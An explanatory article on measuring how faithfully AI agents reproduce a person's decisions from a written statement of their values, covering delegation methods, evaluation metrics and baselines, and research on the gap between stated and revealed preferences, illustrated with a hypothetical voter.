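# How well AI agents predict a person's decisions from written statements of their values

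## What is an AI agent that decides from a person's stated values?

An AI agent that decides from a person's stated values is a computer program that reads a written account of what the person cares about, then chooses, votes or advises in their place. It usually uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in plain language.

Joan Pereira, a hypothetical retired bus driver, owns a small house in a town that is holding an advisory vote on zoning. The measure would allow four-storey apartment buildings near bus routes, on streets where the rules now permit only single houses. The town accepts votes from residents' AI agents. Joan does not want to read forty pages of zoning text, so she writes one page about herself. She writes that she wants young families to be able to afford to live in the town, distrusts developers, would pay more tax for better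 buses, and thinks the council rushes things. She gives the page to an agent and tells it to vote as she would.

Joan is the principal, the person an agent decides for. Economists have long used the word for anyone who hands a task to someone else, and they usually worry that the agent has interests of its own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) points out that an AI agent with no interests of its own may still choose badly, because the principal could not put everything she wanted into words.

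Joan's page is a value document, a text that sets out what the principal values and how they want decisions made. The principal may write it or just approve it, since people often have help. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a researcher works with each participant on an "agent description", which the participant can edit or delete, and later compares the agent's survey answers with the participant's own. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text document of what it learns, which the user can correct at any time. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) surveys "delegation assistants", which developers build to plan trips and other tasks around a user's preferences. In the workshops in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*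 (2025), people trained an agent to speak for them in future medical decisions.

A person's values alone don't determine their decisions. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a value (what someone deems important) from a belief (what someone takes to be true) and a preference (what someone selects over something else). Joan's page contains mostly values. To vote, she needs a preference between the measure passing and failing, and to get from her values to that preference she needs beliefs, for instance about whether apartments near bus stops would bring rents down. Her page doesn't include that belief, so the agent has to use either its guess at Joan's belief or its own.

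Researchers learn about preferences from what people say they want or would choose (stated preferences) and from what their actual choices indicate they want (revealed preferences). If Joan tells a neighbour that she favours apartments but signed a petition last year against a block on her own street, the first is a stated preference and the second is evidence of a revealed one. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists never went that far, and philosophers still disagree about whether a preference is a mental state that causes choices or just a pattern in the choices.

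Fidelity is how closely an agent's decisions match those the principal makes or would make. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for how closely a model's predictions reproduce each person's own answers. The simplest measure of fidelity is the match rate, the share of a person's decisions that the agent predicts correctly. An agent that gets 10 of Joan's 13 choices right has a match rate of 77%.

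*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard, under which an agent represents a person if it behaves so that the group's procedure yields an equivalent outcome. Read literally, that would count Joan as well represented by an agent that votes differently than she would in a landslide, because the result would be the same. Fidelity is stricter because it depends on the agent's vote itself.

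### Three ways to give a model the document

The simplest method is to put the document in the prompt, which is the text a model receives each time it runs. The agent's software combines Joan's page with the wording of the measure and an instruction to vote as she would, then sends this to the model, which answers yes or no. This does not change the model, so the next day it has no information about Joan unless the software sends her page again. A description of a person given to a model in this way is called a persona. A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed data about one real person and asked to answer as that person.

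Retrieval suits a longer record. Software stores Joan's emails, notes and old survey answers, searches them for passages relevant to housing, and adds only those passages to the prompt. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built such a system to imitate a member of their team in conversation, using ten years of private messages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that retrieval quality limits the quality of the result. If a search for "zoning" misses the email in which Joan complained about parking, for example, the model never receives it.

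In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the model on Joan's writing or her past answers, which adjusts the model's internal numerical weights until it tends to reply as she does. According to the same review, fine-tuning needs far more computing than the other two methods and risks fitting quirks that do not carry over to new questions. It also needs a lot of data about each user, and a single page provides very little.

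For that reason, much of the fine-tuning work pools data from many people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes one such model, Centaur, whose developers trained it on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. This training teaches a model how people respond in general, but nothing about Joan in particular.

Most studies of digital twins put the information about a person in the prompt, according to Wellyanto and colleagues, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds the same approach in simulations of survey respondents more broadly. The prompts can be long. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe twins that Park and colleagues made by inserting the transcript of a two-hour interview, about 6,500 words per person, and others that Toubia and colleagues made from a survey of more than 500 questions. Joan's page is much shorter than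 either, and *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) warns that compressing a person's history into a profile saves effort but loses information.

The best method depends partly on what the agent is for. Wellyanto and colleagues report on two earlier attempts to impersonate individuals from their messages. In the first, fine-tuning beat prompting. In the second, fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style, but methods based on retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. The second result is probably more relevant to an agent that votes on Joan's behalf, because the agent doesn't need to sound like her.

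### The chain from values to a decision

For the agent to vote as Joan would, and for the right reasons, five things must hold. Each can fail in its own way.

1. **Joan knows what she wants.** She may never have weighed cheaper rents against a quiet street, and so have no settled view to report.
2. **She writes it down.** She may leave out whatever seems to her too obvious to mention.
3. **The model understands the text.** It may take "I distrust developers" to mean that she opposes new building.
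4. **The model applies the text to a new case.** It may lean on a sentence that has no bearing on this measure, or ignore one that does.
5. **Joan has not changed since.** Her daughter may have left town for want of an affordable flat a month after Joan wrote the page.

Prediction can run into trouble before an AI is involved, because the person's own preferences may be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of incomplete preference. Some gaps can close in only one way once the person reflects, and others could close in several ways. Some never close, because the person cannot weigh the options' advantages against each other. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when someone asks, and that the framing of the question influences the result. If they are right, Joan's page from January may not contain her answer to a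 question she first meets in June.

When people write down what they want, their most common mistake is leaving something out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled out that layover if they had thought of it.

The steps that the model performs fail often enough that researchers have built tests for them. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences and found that they often identified a preference correctly but then failed to act on it. Comprehension errors were the most common cause, ahead of failures to find or apply the preference. The users were synthetic and language models did the grading, so the figures may not apply exactly to real people. In *Towards Natural Personalization*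 (2026), models did worse when they had to infer a preference for a new scenario from one the user had already expressed, even though the two preferences shared the same underlying reasons.

Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference where it is irrelevant. *PairPref* (2026) paired situations in which a stored preference applied with situations in which it did not. Seven of the eight models could tell the two apart in a multiple-choice test, but in free answers all eight applied the preference to both situations in most of the pairs. An agent that makes this mistake might vote against every measure the council proposes because Joan once wrote that the council rushes things.

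Or the document may have little effect on what the agent writes. In one Habermolt deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words, although nearly all of those agents had a substantial document about their user. Low and colleagues think these opinions may reflect the model's default view of the topic instead of the user's.

Such failures are easy to miss because an agent can match a yes-or-no vote by chance. Suppose each of the five links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. All five then hold only 59% of the time. When a link breaks, the agent will still match Joan's vote about half the time, so its overall match rate would be near 80%, even though it fails to follow her reasoning in about two votes out of five.

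### Predicting a choice and judging what is good

"Vote as I would" and "vote for what is best for me" are different instructions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists what an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their interests, or values more broadly. These can differ when someone lacks information or reasons badly.

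In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. One of their examples is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Workers in surveys rate such shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects a mistake about risk as well as a liking for the company. An agent that reproduced her choices perfectly would buy the shares. An agent that looked after her interests would hesitate, but someone, possibly someone other than her, would have to decide what those interests are.

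Joan's vote on the housing measure also shows how the two tasks differ. She might vote for the apartments knowing that they could lower the value of her house, because she cares about families she has never met. That vote would be against her financial interest, but it would still be her own decision. A principal can also mix the tasks on purpose. If Joan writes "stop me when I am about to do something foolish with money", an agent that obeys her will sometimes have to act differently than she would have.

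### One person and the average person

Predicting how Joan will vote is also a different problem from predicting how the town will vote. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 residents favour the measure and 400 oppose it, and that their agents cast exactly 600 votes for and 400 against, but with the yes votes distributed at random among the agents. The total would be exactly right, but only about 520 agents would vote the way their residents wanted. If every agent voted yes, 600 would vote the way their residents wanted, but the total would include no votes against the measure.

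Language models predict the average answer to a question much better than they predict how one person's answer differs from that average. Ahn and colleagues split each human answer into these two parts. Across 133 questions, the model's average answers had a correlation of .774 with the human averages, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in individual deviations. The two fine-tuned models that the study compared with their originals were no better at predicting these deviations.

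Although models are better at predicting averages, they still often get them wrong. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the study that supplied those 133 questions, measured 164 outcomes in all, and the twins' average differed from the human average by a statistically significant margin on 105 of them. A model can correctly predict which questions draw higher answers than others and still get the average answer to each one wrong.

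## How can we tell whether an agent decides as the person would?

To test Joan's agent, a researcher has it predict decisions that Joan also makes for herself, then compares the two. The agent must not already have her answers, or it could score well by repeating them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents from interviews with 1,052 Americans and had each agent predict its person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Before scoring the predictions, they compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and dropped 27 survey questions that resembled something the interviewer had asked.

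The principal can also spoil the comparison. If Joan knows someone will check her vote against her page, she may vote to match the page. Ellis and Huang had participants write instructions for an agent and later make their own choices, without telling them that those choices would serve as the benchmark.

The researcher then has to turn the two sets of answers into a score. There are several ways to do this, and the same agent can score well by one and poorly by another.

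### Match rate and accuracy

The match rate, the share of decisions the agent predicts correctly, suits decisions with a few distinct options. It depends heavily on which decisions the researcher picks. Ellis and Huang asked people to choose between two lotteries at a time, and in some pairs one lottery was clearly better. An agent with no information about the person matched 65% of the choices, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The extra 15 points came from what the agent could work out about the lotteries and about people in general.

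An agent can also score well on a short test by luck. One that chose by coin flip would match at least 10 of Joan's 13 choices about once in 22 attempts. If 267 such agents were tested, one for each person Ellis and Huang analysed, about a dozen would do that well. The match rate counts every decision equally, so an agent that matched Joan on twelve parking votes but sold her house against her wishes would score 92%.

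A near-certain prediction and a hesitant one also count the same. If the agent states a probability, the researcher can instead use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if Joan votes yes, 0 if she votes no). Lower scores are better. An agent that gives Joan a 90% chance of voting yes scores 0.01 if she does and 0.81 if she doesn't. In a town where 60% vote yes, stating 60% for every resident scores 0.24, so a useful agent has to score below that. Park and colleagues compared their twins' probabilities with a similar baseline, based on the share of participants who gave each answer.

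For answers on a numerical scale, most studies of digital twins measure the distance between the prediction and the answer:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a digital twin that predicts 6. The error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For yes-or-no questions coded 0 and 1, the same formula gives the share of predictions that match the person's answers. This makes it easy to average both kinds of question into one figure, as *Twin-2K-500* (2025) does for the twins that Toubia and colleagues built from their long survey.

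Cautious guesses can score well on this kind of accuracy. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale, always guessing the middle scores 75%, compared with 50% for always guessing one end. On the questions Peng and colleagues used, random answers scored 62.9%. Scores also rise when the scale is much wider than the spread of people's answers. If a question asks how many parking spaces each apartment should have, from 0 to 10, and everyone in town answers 1 or 2, any guess of 1 or 2 scores at least 90%.

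### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People don't always repeat themselves. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same survey questions two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers were the same. It seems unfair to expect an agent to predict Joan better than she predicts herself, so some studies divide:

relative accuracy = the agent's accuracy ÷ retest consistency

Dividing an agent's accuracy by people's consistency can give a high score even to a program that ignores the person. In an invented example, an agent matches 68% of people's survey answers, and the people themselves repeat 80% of their answers when asked again. The study divides 68 by 80 and reports 85%, which a reader might easily take to mean that the agent has captured 85% of what there is to know about each person. But a program that always gives the most common answer to each question matches 64%, and the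 study would report 80% for it.

All that the agent gained from its information about individuals was the four points between 64 and 68. A better summary compares those points with the 16 that separate the constant guess from the retest:

share of the gap closed = (68 − 64) ÷ (80 − 64) = 25%

Real data can look worse than this. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the *Twin-2K-500* evaluation, predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the language model reached 89.0%.

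The divisor also depends on how long the researchers wait before asking again. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's own panels, whose members were interviewed two years apart. The two-week figure was higher on 108 of 131 questions. If people in the invented study repeated only 70% of their answers after two years, the agent's same predictions would have a relative accuracy of 97% instead of 85%.

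### Correlation in two directions

A correlation measures whether higher values in one list go with higher values in another. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. In a table with a row for each resident and a column for each survey question, researchers who study digital twins compute correlations along the rows or down the columns, and the two results are not comparable.

Correlation across people uses one column. For the question "How strongly do you support apartments near bus routes?", it measures whether residents who gave higher answers also received higher predictions. A constant guess can't score here because it doesn't distinguish between residents. (Strictly, the correlation is then undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero.)

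This measure is unaffected by errors that shift every prediction by the same amount. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. One pair of twins, built from demographics only, predicts 3 for both. Another pair, built from detailed personal data, predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second puts the people in the right order. The right order may not be enough in a vote, because an agent system could rank every resident of Joan's town correctly by support for the ballot measure but place all of them 20 points too high, turning many opponents into yes votes.

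A positive correlation also doesn't prove that the agent used anything particular to Joan. Predictions based only on age and party will correlate with opinions wherever old and young people, or left and right, disagree. Even a model with no personal information can score above zero if participants saw different versions of a question. In Peng and colleagues' study, such a model scored 0.08 for that reason.

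Correlation across questions uses one row and measures whether the agent predicts higher answers for the questions on which Joan's answers are higher. But people's answers tend to rise and fall together from one question to the next. Suppose Joan's support is 90 for safer crossings, 70 for bus shelters and 20 for higher parking fines, while the town's averages are 80, 60 and 30. The averages correlate with her answers at 0.99, although they contain no information about her.

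Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, scored the same twins both across people and across questions. On a set of reasoning and judgement tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce. The correlations across questions were medium to large, so a study that reports only those can make the same predictions look much better. People's real answers also tend to follow the average. Ahn and colleagues found that a person's own answers correlated at 0.415 with the average answers of everyone else.

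### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues explain these disagreements between measures by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The general tendency is how far a person's answers run above or below other people's across all questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of their answer to this particular question that neither of those explains, and noise is the part that would not recur if someone asked again. Here is how Joan's support for the apartments might break down on a scale from 0 to 100, again with invented numbers:

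| Part | Points | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 55 | The average answer in the town |
| General tendency | +5 | Joan gives higher answers than most people on everything |
| Person-by-item signal | +20 | She cares about young families who can't find a home |
| Noise | −4 | A cement truck blocked her street that morning |
| Her answer | 76 | |

We can't separate these parts from a single answer of 76. Averaging many residents' answers to a question gives the item mean, and averaging Joan's differences from the item means over many questions estimates her general tendency. To separate the last two parts, we have to ask the same questions again. If she answers 83 a month later, some of her distance from the town's average has persisted and some has changed. With thousands of such pairs, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation is signal and how much noise.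 Few datasets allow this because researchers rarely ask people the same question twice, but *Twin-2K-500* repeated 88 questions.

An agent that predicts the item mean, 55, is off by 21 points and is 79% accurate. If it also uses Joan's general tendency, it predicts 60 and scores 84%. If it uses the person-by-item signal as well, it predicts 80 and scores 96%. The agent could therefore get most of its score without reading her page.

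The measures differ in which parts an agent must predict in order to score well:

| Measure | Item mean raises the score | General tendency raises it | Person-by-item signal raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy (1 − error ÷ range) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy ÷ retest consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation across people, one question | No | Yes | Yes |
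| Correlation across questions, one person | Yes | No | Yes |
| De-meaned R² | No | Yes | Yes |

The correlation across questions does not measure whether an agent captures Joan's general tendency to answer high or low, because adding five points to every prediction for her leaves the pattern of highs and lows unchanged.

Ahn and colleagues prefer the measure in the last row, de-meaned R². They subtract the item mean from every answer and every prediction, correlate what remains over all people and questions together, and square the result. This gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. An agent that always predicts the item mean gets no credit, because subtracting the mean reduces all its predictions to zero. But an agent that predicts every deviation at half its true size still gets a perfect score, so de-meaned R² is best reported with a measure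 of error.

The person-by-item signal matters most for Joan because she is delegating a vote on one measure. Her tendency to give high answers in surveys does little to predict whether she wants apartments on her street.

### Why noise limits every predictor

No agent can predict the noise in residents' answers. Suppose the residents' differences from the item means have a variance (average squared size) of 500, of which 50 comes from general tendency, 250 from person-by-item signal and 200 from noise. The best possible agent would predict the first two parts perfectly and account for 300 of the 500, or 60%. Ahn and colleagues call this share the test–retest ceiling.

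The person's own earlier answer falls short of this limit because it contains noise too, although people often assume that it marks the limit. In this example, the earlier answer correlates with the later one at 0.60 and so accounts for 36% of the variation. The ideal agent's predictions would correlate with the later answer at 0.77. In real data, Ahn and colleagues found that an earlier answer recovered only 58% of the person-by-item signal.

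The match rate works the same way. If Joan has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 89% of the time, independently on each occasion, her answers on two occasions will agree about 80% of the time. An agent that always gave her usual answer would match 89% of her decisions, for a relative accuracy of 111%.

Whether an agent should reproduce the noise in a person's decisions depends on what the agent is for. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated respondent as a failure if it answers more consistently than people do, because researchers use such respondents to study how a population behaves. People's answers shift with the format and order of the questions, and a simulation whose answers don't change will miss those effects. The paper cites an experiment in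 which people judged their life as a whole and one area of it. The two judgements correlated at about 0.32 when the general question came first and about 0.67 when it came second. Joan, by contrast, would probably be happy with an agent that voted according to her usual opinion and ignored the effect of her bad mornings.

### What to compare the score with

A score means little unless it is compared with what a less informed method would have scored on the same questions. Kutzner and colleagues recommend comparing simulations with base rates for each demographic group and with the same model given no personal description, rather than with chance. For an agent that acts for one person, a full comparison would include seven baselines.

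- Random guess: This gives 50% on a yes-or-no vote, but only 35% on the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, many of which had more than two options. An agent that beats it may have done no more than understand the question.
- The same model with no personal information: The software sends the model the text of the measure without Joan's page. The difference between the two scores is what her page contributed.
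- Demographics only: Peng and colleagues used 14 facts, including age, education, income and political party. If Joan's page does no better than this, she could have filled in a form.
- The item mean, or the most common answer where the options have no order: In Park and colleagues' survey, always giving the most common answer matched 59.3% of answers.
- A simple statistical model: Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic formula for attitudes to risk to each person's earlier lottery choices, and it matched 75% of the later ones. A language model that can't beat a formula with so few moving parts may not be worth its cost on that task.
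- A human who knows the person: Joan's daughter could predict the same votes. If she does better than the agent, Joan has a reason to ask her instead. A stranger who has read only Joan's page would be a useful addition, because it would help to show whether a failure lies in the page or in the model's reading of it.
- The person's own retest: This shows how much Joan's answers vary when nobody is predicting them, though as a limit it is too low.

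The item mean is useful as a diagnostic because it shows how much of a score an agent could earn without distinguishing one person from another. It couldn't serve as a voting agent, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the question being predicted, and Joan's agent won't have those before the vote. Ahn and colleagues note that one earlier study left such baselines out for this reason. Researchers can also take the average from a different group of people. When Park and colleagues used the most common answers from the public 2022 survey, those answers matched 56.3% of their participants' answers on the 132 questions they could compare.

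Statistical models can have the same advantage over a language model. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, which predict an answer by sorting people through a series of yes-or-no tests. They trained the trees using other participants' answers to the target question, so the results show how much a survey record can reveal when such answers exist. A new ballot measure has no such answers, so the results are a poor guide to how well an agent could predict a person's vote on it.

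Another check, which needs no new data, is to score the predictions made for each person against someone else's answers and see how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, the agent was not using information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues ran this test 10,000 times on one dataset, and de-meaned R² dropped from 4.44% to almost nothing, so the twins' small success there depended on matching each twin to the right person.

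Such checks are rare. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents. By their criteria, 35 tested only whether the averages matched, and 11 also tested the spread of answers. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, but none reported an item-mean baseline.

### Which decisions to predict

A study with the right measure and baselines can still test the wrong thing. Most studies have agents predict survey answers, which are easy to collect but are the weakest evidence of how a person decides. Joan can tell a survey that she supports new apartments without giving anything up. Kutzner and colleagues argue that matching survey answers cannot show that a simulation predicts actions that require people to give something up, such as accepting a job or buying a heat pump. A model may even exaggerate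 how closely survey answers and actions are related. Kutzner and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs were only moderately related to what they shared, while in simulated respondents the relation was almost perfect.

We can next ask Joan about a hypothetical choice, such as whether she would vote for a measure if it lowered the value of her house by 5%. She has to weigh the measure against the drop in value, as she would in a real decision, but she loses nothing if she answers carelessly.

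Choices with money at stake are stronger evidence. Ellis and Huang paid each participant according to one decision drawn at random from four sets of decisions, one made by the participant and three by AI agents, so a vague instruction to an agent could cost the participant money. Park and colleagues used games with real payments, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. In these games, predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21, so the baseline was only 0.07 worse than the retest.

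Behaviour in the field ranks highest. This includes what people buy, sign, join and vote for when no researcher has set up the choice. Kutzner and colleagues cite research that found only a moderate relation between what people do in laboratory games and what they do outside them. They knew of no study that had tested simulated respondents against behaviour beyond laboratory tasks and economic games. They also complain that researchers often support claims about forecasting with evidence from exploratory work, such as trying out the wording of a questionnaire.

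The ranking applies when the aim is to predict what someone will do. Kutzner and colleagues accept that survey answers are the right target if a council only wants to know how residents feel about a plan. Field behaviour also has practical drawbacks, because it happens once and under conditions that nobody controls. For example, Joan may miss a council meeting because the bus did not come.

Her vote is a real decision, but one vote in a thousand will rarely change the result, so she may give it hardly more thought than a survey question. If the ballot is secret, researchers can't see how she voted. The nearest substitute is to ask volunteers to fill in ballots that count before they see their agents' choices, and to let researchers compare the two.

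## How far do people's choices depart from what they say, and which counts?

An agent that understood Joan's page perfectly would still get some of her decisions wrong, because people don't always choose what they say they would. Economists and psychologists have measured this gap in choices about payments, health habits, partners and gambles. The gap varies widely, and some of it comes from errors in measuring the choices.

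### Saying and paying

Economists ask people what they would pay for something, then compare the answers with what people pay when the money is real. They call the difference hypothetical bias. In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (2001), List and Gallet pooled 29 experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

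Some of those experiments used one method for the hypothetical question and another for the real payment, so the change of method may have caused part of the difference. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only studies that used the same method for both. That left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The stated amount averaged 2.6 times the real one, but the median ratio was 1.35. Ten extreme comparisons, with an average ratio of 10.3, pulled the mean up. The other 73 averaged 1.54.

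Later estimates also vary. Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018) analysed 131 studies, and Ohio State University announced the result under the headline *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* pooled 77 studies and found a smaller gap, with people overstating what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products.

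Correcting for overstatement works fairly well for groups, but it can fail for individuals because they may not all overstate by the same factor. Murphy and colleagues could predict a group's average payment from its average stated amount, using a simple curve. They estimated that stated amounts of about $10 were roughly accurate, while those of $32.50 were about double the real figure. But suppose half the people in a group pay exactly what they said and the other half pay nothing. The group has overstated by a factor of two, and an agent that halves every statement will be wrong about every person.

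Some studies try to reduce overstatement by reminding people of their budget, warning them about it, or adjusting the answers for how certain people feel. In the nine studies that reported results with and without such techniques, the median ratio was 2.66 without them and 1.18 with them. Someone helping Joan write that she "would pay more tax for better buses" could ask how much more, and what she would give up.

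### Intentions, attitudes and values

Most of Joan's page is about attitudes and values, which have no price attached. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's attitudes with their behaviour and found correlations rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Later reviews found stronger correlations. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38.

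Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined the results of several large meta-analyses. Attitudes correlated with later behaviour at 0.30 across 426 studies, and intentions at 0.42 across 465. If half the people in a study intend to do something and half end up doing it, an agent that predicts everyone will act as they intended would be right for 71% of them at a correlation of 0.42, and for 65% at 0.30. In an earlier analysis by Paschal Sheeran, which Prestwich et al. (2015) describe, intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour, compared with about 18% for a correlation of 0.42.

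Much of this success comes from habit. Many people who intend to exercise already do. When studies took past behaviour into account, the correlations fell to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

A correlation also doesn't show what happens when someone's intentions change. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. According to Conner and Norman, these treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average but changed behaviour by only 0.36. In a later analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, the figures were 0.45 and 0.15. If writing her page makes Joan newly determined to walk to the shops, an agent that takes what she wrote about it at face value will probably overestimate how much she walks.

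Some statements predict behaviour better than others. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated with behaviour at about 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable, and at 0.27 among those whose intentions did not. Kraus found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them or had formed them through direct experience. Attitudes about whether an activity is pleasant correlated with behaviour at 0.30, compared with 0.19 for attitudes about whether it is useful or healthy. "I enjoy taking the bus" is therefore probably a better guide to Joan's travel than "buses are good for the town".

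How strongly people's values relate to their behaviour depends on the value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) ran three studies of how people's values relate to common behaviours that express them. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition; moderate for hedonism, power, self-direction and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone); and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence (concern for people one knows).

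Social pressure probably explains some of these differences. Most people help a friend who asks, whether or not they rank benevolence highly. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when people feel pressure to act or find the action difficult.

Values seem to influence choices mainly by making some options more attractive than others. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about hypothetical situations and chose between two actions that expressed different values. Their values were related to their choices, but not once the analysis controlled for how attractive they found each action. Joan's agent therefore has to work out how attractive she would find this particular measure, using her general values only as a starting point.

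Similar problems arise when people describe their ideal partner. The psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked 163 students what they wanted in a partner and then invited them to speed-dating events. The students' stated ideals did not predict whom they liked there. But in a 2024 study of 10,358 people in 43 countries, Eastwick and colleagues found that people thought somewhat better of partners who matched their ideals across 35 traits, with a standardised effect of 0.19. The effect fell to 0.11 when the analysis accounted for what people in general want. So part of the apparent success of personal ideals came from wishes that most people share, much as the item mean can account for most of a digital twin's score.

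### Choices are noisy too

So far, behaviour has served as the standard and statements as the thing to test. Research on risk shows why that can be unfair. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking over a full day. Some were questionnaires about how willing people were to take risks. Others were laboratory tasks, mostly with real money, such as choosing between gambles. A third group covered risky activities in people's own lives, such as smoking and drug use. The average correlations between measures were low:

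| | Stated willingness | Laboratory choices | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Laboratory choices | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported activities | | | 0.18 |

People's statements hardly correlated with their laboratory choices, but the laboratory choices hardly correlated with each other either. A person who took big risks in one task was almost as likely as anyone else to be cautious in the next. Statements matched people's real-life activities better than the laboratory choices did, but the statements and activities were both self-reported, so they may agree partly because of how people describe themselves.

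Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found a similar pattern among risk measures in data from 579,114 people. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the gap is noise. Even if statements and tasks reflected exactly the same preference, random error of this size would limit the correlation between them to about 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or lower between different kinds of measure. Dividing 0.1 by 0.39 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.26 without noise. Correcting for noise therefore narrows the gap but leaves most of it. Bagaïni and colleagues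 also concluded that poor reliability was not the main reason the measures disagreed.

Measures may also disagree because they cover different things. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) surveyed 760 people about their habits and personalities for *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*. A general liking for risk stopped being a useful predictor of how often people took risks once the analysis included impulsivity and thrill-seeking. Attitudes to health and social risks remained useful, mostly for behaviour of the same kind. Statements about career, safety and recreational risks did not help predict overall risk-taking. If this holds for other preferences, a statement such as "I'm careful with money" will be less useful than a description of what the person does when a salesman offers them a loan.

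### Why words and choices differ

People sometimes say what makes them look good. A resident who tells a public meeting that she would happily pay more tax gains approval without paying anything. Her behaviour when the bill arrives is better evidence of what she wants. But Beshears and colleagues point out that choices can also be for show. Someone might sign a petition because the neighbour holding the clipboard is watching.

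People with weak self-control can mean what they say and still not do it. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a person who gives anything in the future half the weight of anything happening now. She can make an investment that costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Her view of it depends on when she is asked:

- Well in advance, she halves both figures: −2 + 3 = +1, so she plans to invest.
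- On the day, she halves only the benefit: −4 + 3 = −1, so she puts it off.

If someone asks her again the next day whether she will invest later, she will sincerely say yes, and she may keep putting it off for years. Real savers behave similarly. At one company, two-thirds of the workers who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of them planned to save more within two months, and almost none did.

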